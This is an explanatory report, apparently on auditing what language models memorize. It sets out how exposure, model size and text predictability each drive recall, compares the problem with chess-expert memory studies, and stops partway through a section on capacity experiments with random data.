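# Separating Memorization Capacity from Exposure Frequency When Auditing What Language Models Learned

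## Why strong recall has more than one explanation

In a page-retrieval experiment in *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter language model trained on each item 16 times ranked the right answer first for 67.4% of those items. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on each item only twice did so for 64.3%. It would be hard to tell from the two scores alone which came from repetition and which from size.

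A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, the corpus, and it sometimes reproduces passages from that corpus word for word. Researchers usually call this memorization, and it worries people whose private details or copyrighted work ended up in a corpus. An auditor has to work out why the model reproduced a passage. The developer may have left hundreds of copies of it in the data, the model may be large enough to retain a passage after processing it once or twice, or the next words may be so predictable that almost any competent model would have produced them. Because "memorization" already suggests a cause, this report uses the more neutral word "recall" for any measured sign that a model reproduces or favours a text.

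### How training changes what a model predicts

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" should be more likely than "chair" or "moon". The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

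During training the model processes text in batches. For each batch an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, and nudges the parameters so that those tokens become a little more probable next time. The loss is the score that this procedure pushes down. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T tokens, of log p(token, given the tokens before it)

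so a lower loss means a better-predicted text. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each of them 90% has a loss of 0.11. One run through the whole corpus is a pass (an "epoch" in most papers), and a developer may make one pass or several.

After training, a model's parameters are fixed, and a decoding rule turns its output probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always yields the same continuation. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the continuation varies. Neither rule shows where in the parameters a passage is stored. Lemley and Cooper explain that even the people who build a model typically cannot point to the place that holds a particular text, the way they could with a file on a disk. Auditors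 therefore have to work from the model's behaviour, meaning the text it generates and the probabilities it computes.

### Exposure, capacity and structure

Exposure is the number of times a model processed a text in training. It differs from the number of copies, which is how often the text occurs in the corpus, usually by a count of exact matches:

exposure = copies × passes

With a single pass over the data, the number of copies equals the number of exposures, and papers often report only copies, so the two are easy to confuse. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in a training set, labelled the groups by number of copies, from 1 to 50, and then made three passes over the data. Their ten-copy group therefore had about 30 exposures.

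Extra training passes can raise recall even when the dataset contains no extra copies of a document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over the same documents and tested after each pass how well those documents could be distinguished from unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the test scored 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. It scored 0.620 on a model that received the same total amount of training in one pass over twice as many documents.

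An exact count of copies can also be too low, because it misses near-duplicates. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact match from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences. The team searched the corpus for a random few of those it still completed and found near-duplicates of each one, which the filter had missed because they differed slightly. A count of zero exact copies therefore does not show that a model was never exposed to a text's content.

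Capacity is the amount of information about its training data that a model can store, usually measured in bits and often per parameter. Two models that processed the same texts equally often can differ in recall because one can store distinct details of more texts. Most studies use the number of parameters as a proxy for capacity, but it is a rough one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites evidence that larger models memorize text faster during training as well as memorizing more of it. A large model may therefore recall more than a small one after two exposures, even when both are far from their capacity limits. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the share of memorized text rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but differs significantly between model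 families.

Structure is the regularity that lets a model predict a text it has never processed, such as a list that counts upwards in Roman numerals. In the strictest version of their experiment, Liu and colleagues removed every stretch of the corpus that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The new model still completed about 1% of the targets, and by then these tended to follow patterns of this kind.

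Ordinary prose has structure too, and its effect can be measured with control texts that the model did not process. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public corpus, and 5,000 from after it. They prompted the model with 50 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next ten exactly. It did for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of what looked like memorization could be matched on text the model never processed. With a 50-token continuation, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Structure is a much less likely explanation for a long exact match, unless the text follows a template.

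Sorting real cases by cause is harder than defining the causes. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied sequences that Pythia, a family of open research models, can continue word for word. They put sequences with at least six duplicates in the corpus in one group, those that follow a repeating or counting template in a second, and the rest in a third. As the models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the training data in the same order, the third group rose from 4.49% to 11.34% of the total. The rise looks like an effect of capacity, since neither heavy repetition nor an obvious pattern accounts for these sequences, but some of them may still be predictable or recur in near-identical form. The team tested for only two kinds of template, most of the leftover code follows other patterns, and much of the leftover prose is legal or religious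 text, which tends to exist in many slightly different versions.

Recall also depends on when a text came up in training. In a 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues found that documents from late batches were easier to detect than those from early ones. Xiong and colleagues give the usual explanation, known as drift, in which updates from later text overwrite what the model learned from earlier text.

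Recall also depends on the prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models emitted more of their training text with longer prompts, as well as with greater capacity and more duplication. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), recall of repeated excerpts was much stronger when the prompt came from the start of an excerpt than when it came from a random point inside. A prompt can even contain the text being tested. When Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, it copied both equally well, so its copying was not evidence that a passage had been in the training data.

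### Four measures, and how they disagree

Extraction means getting a model to generate a training text. Researchers usually test for it by splitting the text into a prefix and a suffix, prompting the model with the prefix, and checking whether the output matches the suffix exactly, often with 50 tokens in each part and greedy decoding. Studies report the share of texts that match as an extraction rate.

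Extraction probability replaces the yes or no with a number. The probability q that one sampled continuation equals the suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Over n independent attempts,

P(the suffix appears at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show that these two measures can disagree on a single 100-token passage. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36, then diverged from the original because the correct token was only the model's second choice. By the usual test, extraction failed, so an audit that relied on greedy decoding would list this passage as safe. Yet if the model had produced the correct token at that position, every later token of the original would have been its top choice. When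 the team sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, q was 16.2%. At that rate, a user would need about six attempts on average to extract the passage and would have an 83% chance of succeeding within ten.

A loss difference requires no generation. It compares how well the model predicts two groups of texts:

loss difference = mean loss on control texts − mean loss on training texts

A positive value means that the model predicts the texts it processed better than comparable texts it did not.

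AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a test separates two groups, such as training texts and control texts. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes it as the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random false one. The test may use the loss or anything else the auditor can compute. Researchers call it membership inference if it aims to decide whether a text was in the training data. An AUC is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are otherwise alike. If all the control texts are newer than the training texts, a test can score well by telling them apart by age.

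A high AUC does not mean that the text can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their membership test flagged most strongly in the 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were training documents, but even the easiest of them to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Two measures of recall can also rank the same models in opposite orders, so a recall figure is of little use to an auditor unless the measure is named. Noor and colleagues ran a membership test on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, and on VaultGemma-1B, a related Google model pretrained with formal privacy protection. The AUC was 0.514 for Gemma-3-1B, barely above guessing, and 0.697 for VaultGemma-1B. But extraction succeeded more often on Gemma-3-1B, 175 times in 2,400, compared with 129 for VaultGemma-1B.

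### One observation, several unknowns

The auditor's difficulty fits into a schematic formula:

R = f(N, E, S)

R is recall on some stated measure, N is model size (standing in for capacity), E is exposure, and S is how predictable the text is without exposure. Timing and prompt stay fixed. The formula is schematic because nobody has written down f, and S has no agreed unit. An audit of one text in one model gives one value of R, which many combinations of N, E and S would produce. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Running the same prompt a thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of R but wouldn't show which combination produced it.

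Models of similar size can need very different amounts of exposure to reach similar recall. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B have roughly the same number of parameters, but at ten copies Noor and colleagues extracted 64.4% of the planted details from the Llama model and almost none from the Gemma model. Gemma-3-1B needed 50 copies to reach 61.7%, while the larger Gemma-2-2B reached 88.1% at ten. Each model has its own dose-response curve, which relates recall to exposure. An auditor who used the Llama curve to estimate how many copies were in Gemma-3-1B's training data could be wrong by a factor of about five.

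Recall can also differ between books when the model is held fixed. Lemley and Cooper describe two novels that were both in the training data of Llama models. Given the first words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all 304 pages. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* produced fluent but invented text. Model size alone cannot explain the contrast, because the same model produced both results. Greater exposure might, since people quote Harry Potter all over the web, but that remains a guess without a count of copies in the training data.

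How readily a model memorizes a text depends partly on the text itself. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that signals from a model before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) predicted which examples it would go on to memorize, with an AUC of at least 0.9 in most combinations of dataset and model. It is less clear how much of this is due to the text's structure, because the datasets include widely circulated material such as the Enron emails, and the original model may already have been trained on some of it.

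*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses recall of famous public-domain texts to estimate how large a model is. This works to the extent that exposure to those texts is high and similar across models. An auditor who wants to measure exposure instead takes the model's size as given and estimates exposure from recall. A single recall score cannot support both inferences without outside information.

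An auditor can separate these explanations by varying one quantity and holding the others fixed. Setting E to zero gives f(N, 0, S), the recall that structure can produce without exposure. Cooper and colleagues used newer Wikipedia passages to measure this. Planting a text a chosen number of times varies E. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models with planted texts, can control both the number of duplicates and the point in training at which they appear. Training models of several sizes on the same data in the same order varies N.

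Even a full set of such experiments would not divide recall into three shares, because the causes interact. A model of any size has nothing of the text to store if it was never exposed to it, and a larger model learns more from each exposure, as Xu and colleagues found. Asking what percentage of a passage's recall is due to repetition is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Counterfactual questions are more likely to be answerable, such as whether recall would have dropped if the text had occurred only once, the model had been smaller, or the text had never been in the corpus.

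The audit's finding depends on whether recall would have dropped without the repeats, regardless of what legal duties follow. If it would have, the auditor has found a data-cleaning failure. The developer left copies or near-duplicates in the corpus, and removing them before the next training run should help.

A model may strongly recall a text that occurred only once or twice in its training data, while control texts show no such recall and smaller models trained on the same data do not recall the text. In that case, the risk comes from the model's size rather than from poor data cleaning. It probably extends to other rare texts in the corpus, including untested ones. To lower the risk, a developer has to leave out sensitive texts, train a smaller model or use a training method that limits the influence of any single text.

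If control texts of the same kind score just as high, the output is not evidence that the model memorized the text. The text may still have been in the corpus, since a model can train on a text and retain nothing measurable of it. But if the corpus contained neither the text nor a near-duplicate, the model memorized none of it and predicted the words from their pattern.

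## What experiments on human experts show about recall

A chess master can look at a board for a few seconds and rebuild most of it from memory. The master may have an unusually large memory, or may have seen so many similar positions that much of the board is already familiar. Psychologists separated these explanations by scrambling the boards and by testing equally strong players on openings they did and did not know. Auditors of language models face a similar problem and can, to a limited extent, run comparable tests with texts.

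### Real and scrambled boards

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose first results date from 1946, found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do but remember positions better. After seeing a position for five seconds or less, the masters and grandmasters he tested typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares, while players below master level did much worse.

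Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the task with a master, a strong club player ("Class A") and a beginner. They took middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces from published games. Each player saw a position for five seconds before a partition hid it, then rebuilt as much as possible on an empty board with no time limit. Chase and Simon also made scrambled boards by moving the pieces of real positions to random squares. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later estimated the scrambled-board results from Chase and Simon's graph. The table shows the average number of pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt.

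| Player | Real positions | Scrambled positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 2.0 |
| Class A player | about 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | 3.0 |

Scrambling the chess pieces changes only their arrangement, while the player, the pieces and the viewing time stay the same. The master recalled twelve more pieces than the beginner from unscrambled boards, but this lead disappeared when the pieces were scrambled. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have the same short-term memory limits as everyone else, and that their advantage comes from recognizing familiar arrangements.

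An auditor can scramble text too, by shuffling the words of a passage and comparing the model's loss on the original and shuffled versions. But shuffling removes both the general regularities of the language and any match with a particular passage in the corpus. A large difference in loss therefore shows that the model has learned something relevant to the passage, but not that it processed that passage in training.

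In a follow-up with nine new chess positions, the master recognized four, each within a second. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly on those four and 79% on the other five, so recognizing a position added very little to what he could do with his general knowledge of chess. The follow-up covered only one player and nine boards, but it illustrates why an auditor also needs control texts that are new and well formed, like the Wikipedia passages from after OLMo 2's training cutoff.

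The choice of real positions mattered as well. Some of the original positions were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that some looked "unreasonable". He placed 62% of the pieces correctly on that set and 81% on nine new positions that avoided exchanges. The beginner improved from 18% to 33%. The master's memory was presumably the same both times, so the 19-point difference in his scores came from how typical the positions were.

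### How chunking works

A chunk is a familiar group of items that a person stores and recalls as one unit. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* gives the digits 31415926535 as an example. Anyone who knows pi can remember them as one chunk but has to remember the ten digits of 9201844341 separately.

Chase and Simon explained chess memory the same way. Over years of play and study, a player stores common groups of pieces in long-term memory, such as a castled king behind its three pawns. On a new board the player recognizes one of these groups, which takes about two seconds, and puts a label for it into short-term memory. The label works like an index entry, in that it leads to the stored group but does not contain the pieces. Short-term memory has room for only a few labels. When the board disappears, the player uses a label to retrieve its group, sets those pieces down in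 quick succession, and pauses before the next group. Roughly,

pieces recalled ≈ labels held × pieces per label

If a chess master can hold only five labels in short-term memory but puts 20 pieces back on the board correctly, each label must stand for a group of about four pieces. On a scrambled board, few groups match anything in long-term memory, so most labels cover a single piece and everyone recalls only a handful of pieces.

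To check that the pauses mark the edges of chunks, Chase and Simon used a second task in which the player could glance back at the board at any time. They assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after a single glance tended to be related: they defended each other, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a color and type. Pieces placed on either side of a new glance were related about as often as expected by chance. The memory task gave nearly the same result when Chase and Simon divided the placements at pauses of two seconds. The pattern of relations within a glance correlated at .89 with the pattern across shorter pauses, where 1.0 would be perfect agreement, and at only .18 with the pattern across longer ones. A later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, confirmed the two-second boundary, though its masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the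 1973 study.

A chess master is usually estimated to know about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words in a college-educated adult's vocabulary. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated this figure through computer simulation and mathematical extrapolation. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought it was too high. The number halves if one chunk can stand for both a group of white pieces and the same group in black, and it falls further if one chunk covers the same group in different parts of the board.

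Gobet and Simon (1996) tested Holding's idea in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defense but moves the pieces to squares where they seldom stand. Masters recalled 77.3% of the pieces with left and right in their usual places and 62.9% after the swap. Class A players' recall fell from 34.5% to 27.5%. Averaged over all the players, recall fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for a computer model that stored each pattern with its exact squares.

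This is good evidence against Holding's claim about location. The evidence against his claim about color is weaker, because exchanging White and Black made no reliable difference to players' recall. Players might use one chunk for both colors, or they might have stored both versions because both are common. The figure of 50,000 is still reasonable, but only as an order of magnitude.

Chunking theory is useful to an auditor because it explains how a person can recall a new item from fragments seen in many older ones. Counting how often the whole item occurred would miss this kind of exposure, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

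The chess program also shows how easily exposure and capacity get mixed up. Its recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns it had stored, but it acquired those patterns by processing more positions, so its size reflected its exposure. The share of memorized text in language models similarly rises with the logarithm of parameter count, but a developer normally fixes that count before training begins.

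Players take in information faster than the original theory of small chunks allowed, and they think about positions in larger units than groups of four pieces. Gobet and Simon therefore added templates, large chunks with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary. A master who recognizes a well-known opening gets the core at once and only has to fill the slots. Gobet and Waters's *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* gives the timings used in CHREST, the program that implements the theory. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, extending an existing chunk takes two seconds, and creating a new chunk takes longer than the five seconds players get to view a position.

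A standard contract with blanks for names and dates is a fair textual equivalent. A model trained on thousands of such contracts may reproduce most of one that was not in its training data. An auditor who wants evidence about one particular contract should look at the names and dates that fill its blanks.

### The lead that survives scrambling

Gobet and Simon showed that stronger chess players usually recall more than weaker ones even from random boards. Textbooks had oversimplified Chase and Simon's result into the lesson that expertise makes no difference on random material. Gobet and Simon found 13 experiments that used random boards with at least 20 pieces and viewing times of three to ten seconds. In 12 of them, the strongest group of players recalled more pieces than the weakest. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would do better in 12 or more of 13 experiments less than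 0.2% of the time. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had one player at each level and two scrambled middle-game boards per player.

Experts' advantage on scrambled boards is small, which is why single experiments repeatedly failed to detect it. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a master might be rated 2,400 and a decent club player 1,800. Players rated 400 points higher recall about one more piece from a scrambled board and about five more from a real one, so scrambling removes roughly four-fifths of the experts' advantage.

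The remaining fifth could have come from guessing, since a player who puts down more pieces will get more right by luck. Gobet and Simon checked their own data and found that, on random boards, masters misplaced an average of 2.4 pieces, experts (the level below master) 5.5 and Class A players 3.9, so masters were not guessing more. Better general memory is also an unlikely explanation. When researchers in the 1920s gave top masters psychological tests, the masters did better only where the material involved chess. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a similar result among university students who were novices. Their ability to reconstruct real positions was the best single predictor of their ratings and accounted for 35% of the differences, while working memory was not a significant predictor.

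Gobet and Simon's explanation is that familiar groups of pieces sometimes turn up on a random board by accident, and a player who knows more groups will notice more of them. CHREST behaves this way, recalling random boards better as it learns patterns from real games, although its short-term memory doesn't change.

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect outside chess. They gathered 45 studies with 55 separate samples, from fields including music, programming, sports and taxi driving. Experts recalled more of the random material in 49 of the 55 samples. The average correlation between expertise and recall was .41 across the 28 samples with enough data to calculate it. Small studies with weak results appeared to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this publication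 bias lowered the average to .29. Expertise is therefore associated with roughly 8% to 17% of the variation in recall (the squares of the two averages).

The correlation was highest in music, at .69, and Sala and Gobet suspect that the musical material was not very random. In most of those samples, people had to recall five notes, each in one of nine positions on the stave. That allows 59,049 sequences (9⁵), far fewer than the ways of placing 25 chess pieces on 64 squares. An auditor who tests a language model on short random strings from a small alphabet has the same problem, because the model has probably processed most of the fragments already.

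### What a random board still contains

In 1998, Vicente and Wang proposed a different account of expert memory, the constraint attunement hypothesis. They argued that real material obeys constraints and that experts have learned to use them, but made no claim about how memory stores the material. In chess, the constraints range from the set of pieces on the board, through the rules of movement and tactics, to strategy and the aim of winning. An expert who sees that White is attacking on one wing can rule out many placements that a novice would have to consider. Under this hypothesis, experts' advantage over novices should grow as the material becomes more constrained and disappear when it is fully random.

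Vicente and Wang offered an explanation for strong players' small lead on scrambled boards, which looks like a counterexample. Ordinary scrambling randomizes where the pieces stand but still uses the set of pieces from a master game, and a strong player may know, for example, how often both queens remain after 20 moves. Vicente and Wang called for a test that randomizes both the pieces and their squares.

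Gobet and Waters tested how well 36 chess players, from weak club players to grandmasters, recalled truly random boards. These boards could have three black knights or three white bishops, and only about one in 34 had the two opposing kings that every legal position has. They measured average recall as a percentage of the pieces on the board.

| Players | Real | Scrambled | Truly random |
|---|---|---|---|
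| Grandmasters | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Class A and B | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Class C and D | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

The correlation between chess rating and recall was .68 on real boards, .36 on scrambled ones and .34 on truly random ones. With age and visual memory held constant, the rating gap between an average club player and a grandmaster corresponded to recalling about 1.25 more pieces on a truly random board. CHREST had predicted a difference of about 1.5 pieces, and Vicente and Wang had predicted no difference.

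I would not call this decisive, and neither did Gobet and Waters.

The grandmasters recalled slightly less than the group below them, the statistical tests were one-sided, and skill explained only about 10% of the variation. Gobet and Waters found no sign that the stronger players had better visual memories, tried harder or guessed more, but they could not rule out that strong players identify pieces faster. Vicente and Wang were right about the broad ordering, since experts' lead was largest on the most constrained boards, but the experiment counts against their specific prediction that the lead would disappear.

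Scrambled text raises the same issue. Shuffling the words of a lease destroys its sentences but keeps its vocabulary, so a model that has processed many leases can still predict "tenant" and "premises". Drawing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary removes that advantage, but a few familiar pairs will still occur by chance. An auditor who treats performance on scrambled text as a pure measure of capacity will therefore count some of what the model learned in training as capacity. Gobet and Waters had the same difficulty because they expected skill to matter on every kind of board. No board could serve as a control for general memory, so they gave their players a separate visual memory test.

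### Equal skill, different familiarity

Chess masters and beginners differ in much more than the number of positions they have seen. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) avoids this problem by comparing expert players of similar general strength who specialized in different openings, the standard sequences of first moves that shape later positions. The players recalled positions and solved problems from inside and outside their specialty. Inside it, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. In a bell-shaped distribution, that is roughly the gap between an average player and one who ranks above 84% of the group.

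This comes closer to the auditor's problem than scrambling does, because every position is a real one. Suppose that group A specializes in opening a, and group B in opening b. An analyst can then calculate

familiarity effect = (A's recall of a − A's recall of b) − (B's recall of a − B's recall of b)

If group A has better memories, that advantage raises both of A's scores and cancels out. If opening a is easier for everyone, that cancels out too. The remaining difference is the benefit of a group's familiarity with its own opening. The equivalent for language models is a pair of models of the same size and design, each trained on texts absent from the other's training data.

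Chess players choose their own openings, and some may have settled on one because its positions already came easily to them. A model experiment can avoid this weakness of the chess version because a developer can assign texts to models at random.

### Training one person's memory

Another way to avoid self-selection is to start with an ordinary person and train them. Digit span is the number of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that a student increased his digit span from 7 to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. Ericsson's later article in Nautilus, *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, gives the final figure as 82, with the digits read out at about one per second.

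Faloon's digit span grew more than tenfold, but Chase and Ericsson (1979) thought his short-term memory had not grown at all. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, written when he had reached 70 digits, explains that Faloon, a serious runner, coded groups of three or four digits as race times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often used an age, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3.

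Coding alone would not have let Faloon recall 70 digits, because seven groups of four make only 28. He also planned in advance how he would divide each sequence, arranging the groups into larger groups and those into still larger ones, and he used this plan to retrieve the groups. Another trainee invented a good code based on dates and times of day but had no such plan, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits.

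After three months of practice, the researchers switched Faloon from digits to letters for one session. He had no code for letters like the race times he used for digits, and his span dropped back to an ordinary six or so consonants. The test came early in training and involved one person, so it can't show what would have happened at 79 digits. But other signs pointed the same way. Even late in training, Faloon almost never kept more than six digits in the part of a sequence he simply repeated to himself.

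Repeated test items cannot explain the improvement either, because the digits were random each time. Faloon had become better at memorizing digits in general. Auditors may see the same effect in language models, which can also learn to memorize random strings faster. A simple way to check whether a high score reflects general storage or a method that suits one format is to switch to a different kind of material, as Chase and Ericsson did.

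### Where the comparison with models breaks down

A five-second look at a chessboard is more like a prompt than a training update. The look mainly loads a few labels into the player's short-term memory, whereas an update changes a model's parameters. Training is more like the player's earlier years of study. An extraction test differs from both the look and the study, because the model has to supply the missing text from its parameters. To test a chess master this way, an experimenter would have to show half of a position from an old game and ask for the other half.

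People and models differ most in short-term memory. People find familiar boards easier to recall because they can hold only a few labels at once. A language model can draw on its whole prompt while it generates text, so the original chess task would amount to the copying test that OLMo 2 passed equally well on seen and unseen passages.

People also decide how to approach a test. Gobet and Waters offered cash prizes because masters are not keen on random boards. On boards where only a third of the pieces were random, the grandmasters still recalled 28.1%, while CHREST predicted 53%. Some players said they had concentrated on one small area of the non-game boards, which may account for part of the gap. An auditor who tests a model with greedy decoding does not have to account for boredom or changes in tactics.

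The scoring also differs. A chess player who places 16 of 25 pieces correctly gets credit for 16, but a model that gets 49 of 50 tokens right gets no credit in the usual extraction test. Learning that would look gradual under the chess scoring can therefore appear as a sudden jump in the extraction rate.

The experiments on chess players show that familiarity raises recall, but they can't show how recall changes with the number of exposures, because none of them counted exposures. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours of practice, but nobody knows how often a given master has seen a given group of pieces.

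The experiments on human experts also never varied capacity. Chase and Ericsson put the reliable working limit of short-term memory at three or four units and concluded that practice does not raise it. Experimenters cannot raise it either, whereas researchers can choose the size of a language model they train.

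## How much a model can store: experiments on data without structure

To measure how much a language model can store, researchers usually train it on random tokens, because ordinary text contains many patterns the model can recognize. When an experimenter draws every token independently and uniformly from the vocabulary, no sequence helps the model predict any other. Structure (S) then drops out of the schematic formula R = f(N, E, S), and recall (R) depends on model size (N) and exposure (E).

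Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, chose random strings because a model cannot have processed them before and cannot predict them better than chance without storing them. They trained models repeatedly on a single string of 1,024 random letters. Accuracy first rose to the level of guessing among the letters in the string, which Pythia-1B reached after about eight passes, and then climbed more slowly towards 100%. In the first phase the models learned which letters occurred, a regularity that even a random string has, but not their order. If the string used only two different letters, half the predictions would be right at that point, although the model had memorized none of the sequence. A measure of storage therefore has to subtract the accuracy that comes from knowing only which letters occur.

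### From loss to stored bits

A program can use a model's probabilities to compress text. A token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with even odds costs one bit and a nearly certain one costs almost nothing. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, set out the arithmetic for sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without information about the sequence, a model can do no better on average than give each token a probability of 1/2,048. That costs 11 bits per token, or 704 bits for the sequence. Anything below 704 must come from storage:

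stored bits = 704 − the sum, over all 64 tokens, of log₂(1/p)

The number of bits needed to encode a sequence is its average loss multiplied by 64 and divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Guessing gives a loss of 7.62, or about 704 bits. If training lowers the loss on a sequence to 3.81, the model can encode it in 352 bits, and the other 352 are stored in its parameters. A negative difference counts as zero. The model's total is the sum of the stored bits for all the training sequences.

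Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in their models' training set. They measured less than a quarter of a bit of storage per sequence, so their method counts almost nothing that the models did not learn from training.

The measure counts partial learning, unlike an extraction test, but it can miss the early stages. A small model that Tan and colleagues had first trained on Wikipedia text needed 1,165 bits to encode an average random sequence, because it gave high probabilities to tokens likely in English. Training had to remove the excess of 461 bits before the formula registered any storage.

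Natural text has no equivalent of the 704 bits of information in each random sequence. A model may need few bits to encode an English sentence because it stored that sentence or because it learned English, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

### The plateau

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models from scratch on larger and larger sets of random sequences. A model could store nearly all of a small set, so the number of stored bits rose with the amount of data until it levelled off. The team took this plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. The version from a 2026 machine-learning conference, *How much can language models memorize?*, also reports about 3.6.

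Tan and colleagues found the same plateau in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. They trained an adapter with 197,000 parameters on datasets containing 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits, and it stored 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits respectively. Quadrupling the data barely changed the amount stored, so the share stored fell from 43% to 11%.

Storing each parameter at higher precision adds surprisingly little capacity. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased the amount a model could store by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

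Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, rounded the parameters of trained models to fewer bits. At 8 bits, the models kept nearly everything they had stored. At 4 bits, storage fell from about 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Developers often release rounded versions because they take less memory to run, so an auditor who tests only a 4-bit version could underestimate what the original model recalls.

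### Measured capacity depends on exposure

Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 of the 704-bit sequences. If it trains on that many, it processes each one about 400,000 times. Few passages in a real corpus appear nearly that often.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage when models saw each fact far fewer times. They generated biographies of up to 10 million invented people, with random birth dates, employers and other details that carried about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name, and trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on them. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. The calculation used only the loss on names and details, so learning stock phrases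 such as "was born on" did not raise the measured capacity.

In the main experiment, an exposure meant an encounter with a fact, worded differently each time. A model could have 1,000 exposures to a person's birth date in one pass over the data without a duplicate biography, so a filter for exact copies would have removed nothing. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead repeated one fixed biography per person 1,000 times, the models stored slightly less, a drop the researchers attribute to capacity used on sentence structure.

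Longer training has a similar effect on random tokens. Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The model and the amount of data stayed the same, so each sequence had sixteen times as many exposures by the last measurement as by the first. Storage rose by 30% over that period and was still rising slowly at the end.

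Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, fitted a curve to this trade-off. They trained small models on random labels, estimated their capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter, and counted the passes a model needed to get 99% of the labels right. If f is the share of the model's capacity that the dataset fills,

passes needed ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

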